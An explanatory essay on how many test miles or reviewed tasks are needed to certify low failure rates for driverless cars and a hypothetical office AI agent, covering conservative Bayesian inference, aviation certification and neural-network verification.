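Waymo's smaller record in Atlanta is not enough to show whether its cars have fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the cars drove 5.4 million miles there with 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a statistically significant difference. They had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet with the same rate of these crashes as human drivers would have none about 30% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.5 times the human rate.

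Deaths are still the hardest outcome to test. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that number applies only if none of the miles involved a death, and the company's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. RAND's figure also assumes that the system doesn't change, while developers keep updating their cars. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, a single version would need well over a year to drive 275 million miles. The requirement also depends on the human death rate, which changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million. That rate is an average over all US roads, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

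Every mile of car testing takes fuel and time and puts the public at some risk, but a crash that injures someone usually comes to light without a reviewer. For the office agent, the main expense is having people review its work. A fleet of agents could complete 271 million tasks without anyone learning its violation rate if no one reviewed them.

### Starting from a justified belief

RAND's calculation doesn't take into account how engineers built the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study from City, University of London and Heriot-Watt University, reworks RAND's numbers using *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method that includes this information.

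Before the test, the tester states a goal g, which is a violation rate well below the target ε, and a probability θ that the system meets this goal. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would also need a probability for every other possible rate, and few people could justify those. The conservative method assumes the least favourable pattern that fits θ. Systems that meet the goal only just meet it, and all the others are barely worse than the target, where they are hardest to catch. After n clean rollouts, the probability that the violation rate is within the target is then at least

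θ(1 − g)^n ÷ [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^n].

Suppose the company has good grounds to be 90% sure that its office agent leaks in no more than one task in a million. Out of 100 agents with equally good grounds, say 90 are good and leak once in a million tasks, while ten are bad and leak once in 10,000. If reviewers read 7,550 rollouts from each, they will find no leaks from about 89 of the good agents and about five of the bad ones, so roughly 95% of the agents that pass are good. If the company's agent passes, the company can therefore be about 95% sure that it is good, with a quarter of the usual 29,956 labels.

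This 95% differs from a certificate's 95% confidence because a bad agent passes 47% of the time instead of 5%. The result depends on bad agents being rare before the test begins. The table shows how the requirement changes with θ for the office agent and for RAND's death rate when the goal is a rate 100 times better than human drivers'.

| Belief that the system meets the goal | Clean labels for the office agent | Chance that an agent at the target passes | Miles without a death |
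|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 | 0.6% | 476 million |
| 50% | 29,700 | 5% | 273 million |
| 80% | 15,700 | 21% | 144 million |
| 90% | 7,550 | 47% | 69 million |
| 95% | none | 100% | none |

A tester who doubts the system needs more evidence than RAND asked for, and one who is already 95% sure it meets the goal needs no test. Passing the test with a clean record doesn't correct an initial belief that is wrong. If only half of the agents built this way meet the goal, rather than 90%, about a third of those that pass the 7,550-label test don't meet it.

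Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simulation, proofs about safety subsystems, and history. By history they mean the share of similar systems, checked in the same way, that turned out after long use to have no safety faults. History accumulates slowly. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But showing that one earlier agent leaked in fewer than one task in a million takes about three million clean labels, so eight such agents would take 24 million labels to save about 22,400 on the ninth. Years of ordinary use could replace those labels only if leaks became known without anyone checking for them.

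A single failure can cancel the reduction in required test miles. Zhao and colleagues consider a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and a car that has caused one death. An analysis that initially treats every rate as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with a 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal. The conservative method requires more because cars that meet the goal might be almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

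Updates also require more testing. Suppose one version of a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If its engineers are 99% sure that the next version is no worse, that version needs about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. By the same formula, an updated office agent would need about 2,100 labels at 99% confidence or 19,300 at 80%. A company that changes its agent every month would therefore need very good reasons to believe that each change is harmless.

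### What engineers rely on besides testing

Aviation regulators mostly judge how a company develops its software. The standard for airliners, DO-178, requires developers to document and check each stage. A 1992 draft of the standard, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, sets no numerical limit on software error rates, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. The billion-hour requirement excluded software faults.

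The safety record since then is excellent. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, state that no commercial airliner has crashed because software certified under DO-178 failed. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the design was dangerous. Proofs have the same limit. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, proving that a program matches its specification does not show that the specification matches the world.

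Engineers can also design a system so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. Under UK nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. The once-in-10,000 limit is also the office agent's target, and 29,956 representative demands without a failure would support it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems with few interacting parts, so that engineers can analyse how the parts fail.

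For cars, Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot projects before wide release, and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check. It uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of evidence, to judge whether its cars are ready.

Monitoring during a trial can make a system look safer than it is. Companies that test self-driving cars with a human driver on board count how often the driver takes over, and the number tends to fall as the technology improves. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading this as a gain in safety. A driver who rarely needs to act may trust the car more and pay less attention, so the number may fall partly because drivers fail to notice some dangers.

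### When nobody can read the design

Most of this evidence depends on a design that people can inspect. Levy and Perl argue that reading source code and tracing its logic don't work for a neural network, whose behaviour is spread across learned numbers. Exact proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. A track record also carries over less well from one model to the next. Littlewood and Strigini had no way to measure how similar even two conventional programs were, and a model retrained on new data may differ from its predecessor in ways its developers can't list. Without such evidence it is hard to justify a θ of 90%, and at 50% the conservative method saves almost nothing.

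Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief can rest on a simple subsystem built around the network, rather than on the network itself. The subsystem, which might bring the car to a safe stop, uses no machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The researchers admit it is still unclear how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. The subsystem's success rate also depends on which network failures it has to handle, and these change whenever the network changes.

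For the office agent, the mail server could block every message to an outside address once the agent has opened a restricted file. Engineers could verify that rule. It would stop paraphrased text as well as copied text, but it would also block many harmless messages, and it would not stop the agent from sending a salary figure to the wrong colleague. The reply therefore works for violations that a simple condition can rule out. When a violation depends on what a message means, the safe stop would be to ask a person for approval, which requires the human judgments the company wanted to avoid.

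### Target rates for AI

A test also needs a target, and regulators have mostly not set one. Levy and Perl reviewed the EU's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, and China's rules, and found no numerical acceptable failure rate in any of them. They propose that before any testing, a public authority set the rate, and regulators and developers together set the range of conditions it covers. They think developers shouldn't choose the rate because it depends on how much harm society will accept.

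Their worked example, a camera system for emergency braking, borrows aviation's target of one failure per billion hours. The testing method they recommend can't confirm a rate that low by counting errors. It alters an image at random many times, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate the chance of an error. A chance of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the centre, and a sample of practical size has no scores that far out to show whether the curve still fits. In one check against exact counts, the method was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is close for most purposes but 1.7 million times the target. Levy and Perl would use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, while the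 exact formula requires 4.6 billion samples without a failure.

For driverless cars, a more natural reference point is the human driver. Zhao and colleagues cite proposals for cars 100 or 1,000 times safer than the average driver, but test against the human rate itself. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery, where human error is common enough that a moderately reliable machine could reduce the risk. For the office agent, the equivalent would be how often employees send confidential material to the wrong person, which few companies have measured.

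A company could instead work backwards from the harm it will tolerate, as with the aviation figure. If its agent handles 50,000 tasks a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about five leaks a month. Holding the average to one leak a year requires a rate of 1 in 600,000, and certifying that rate takes about 1.8 million clean labels.
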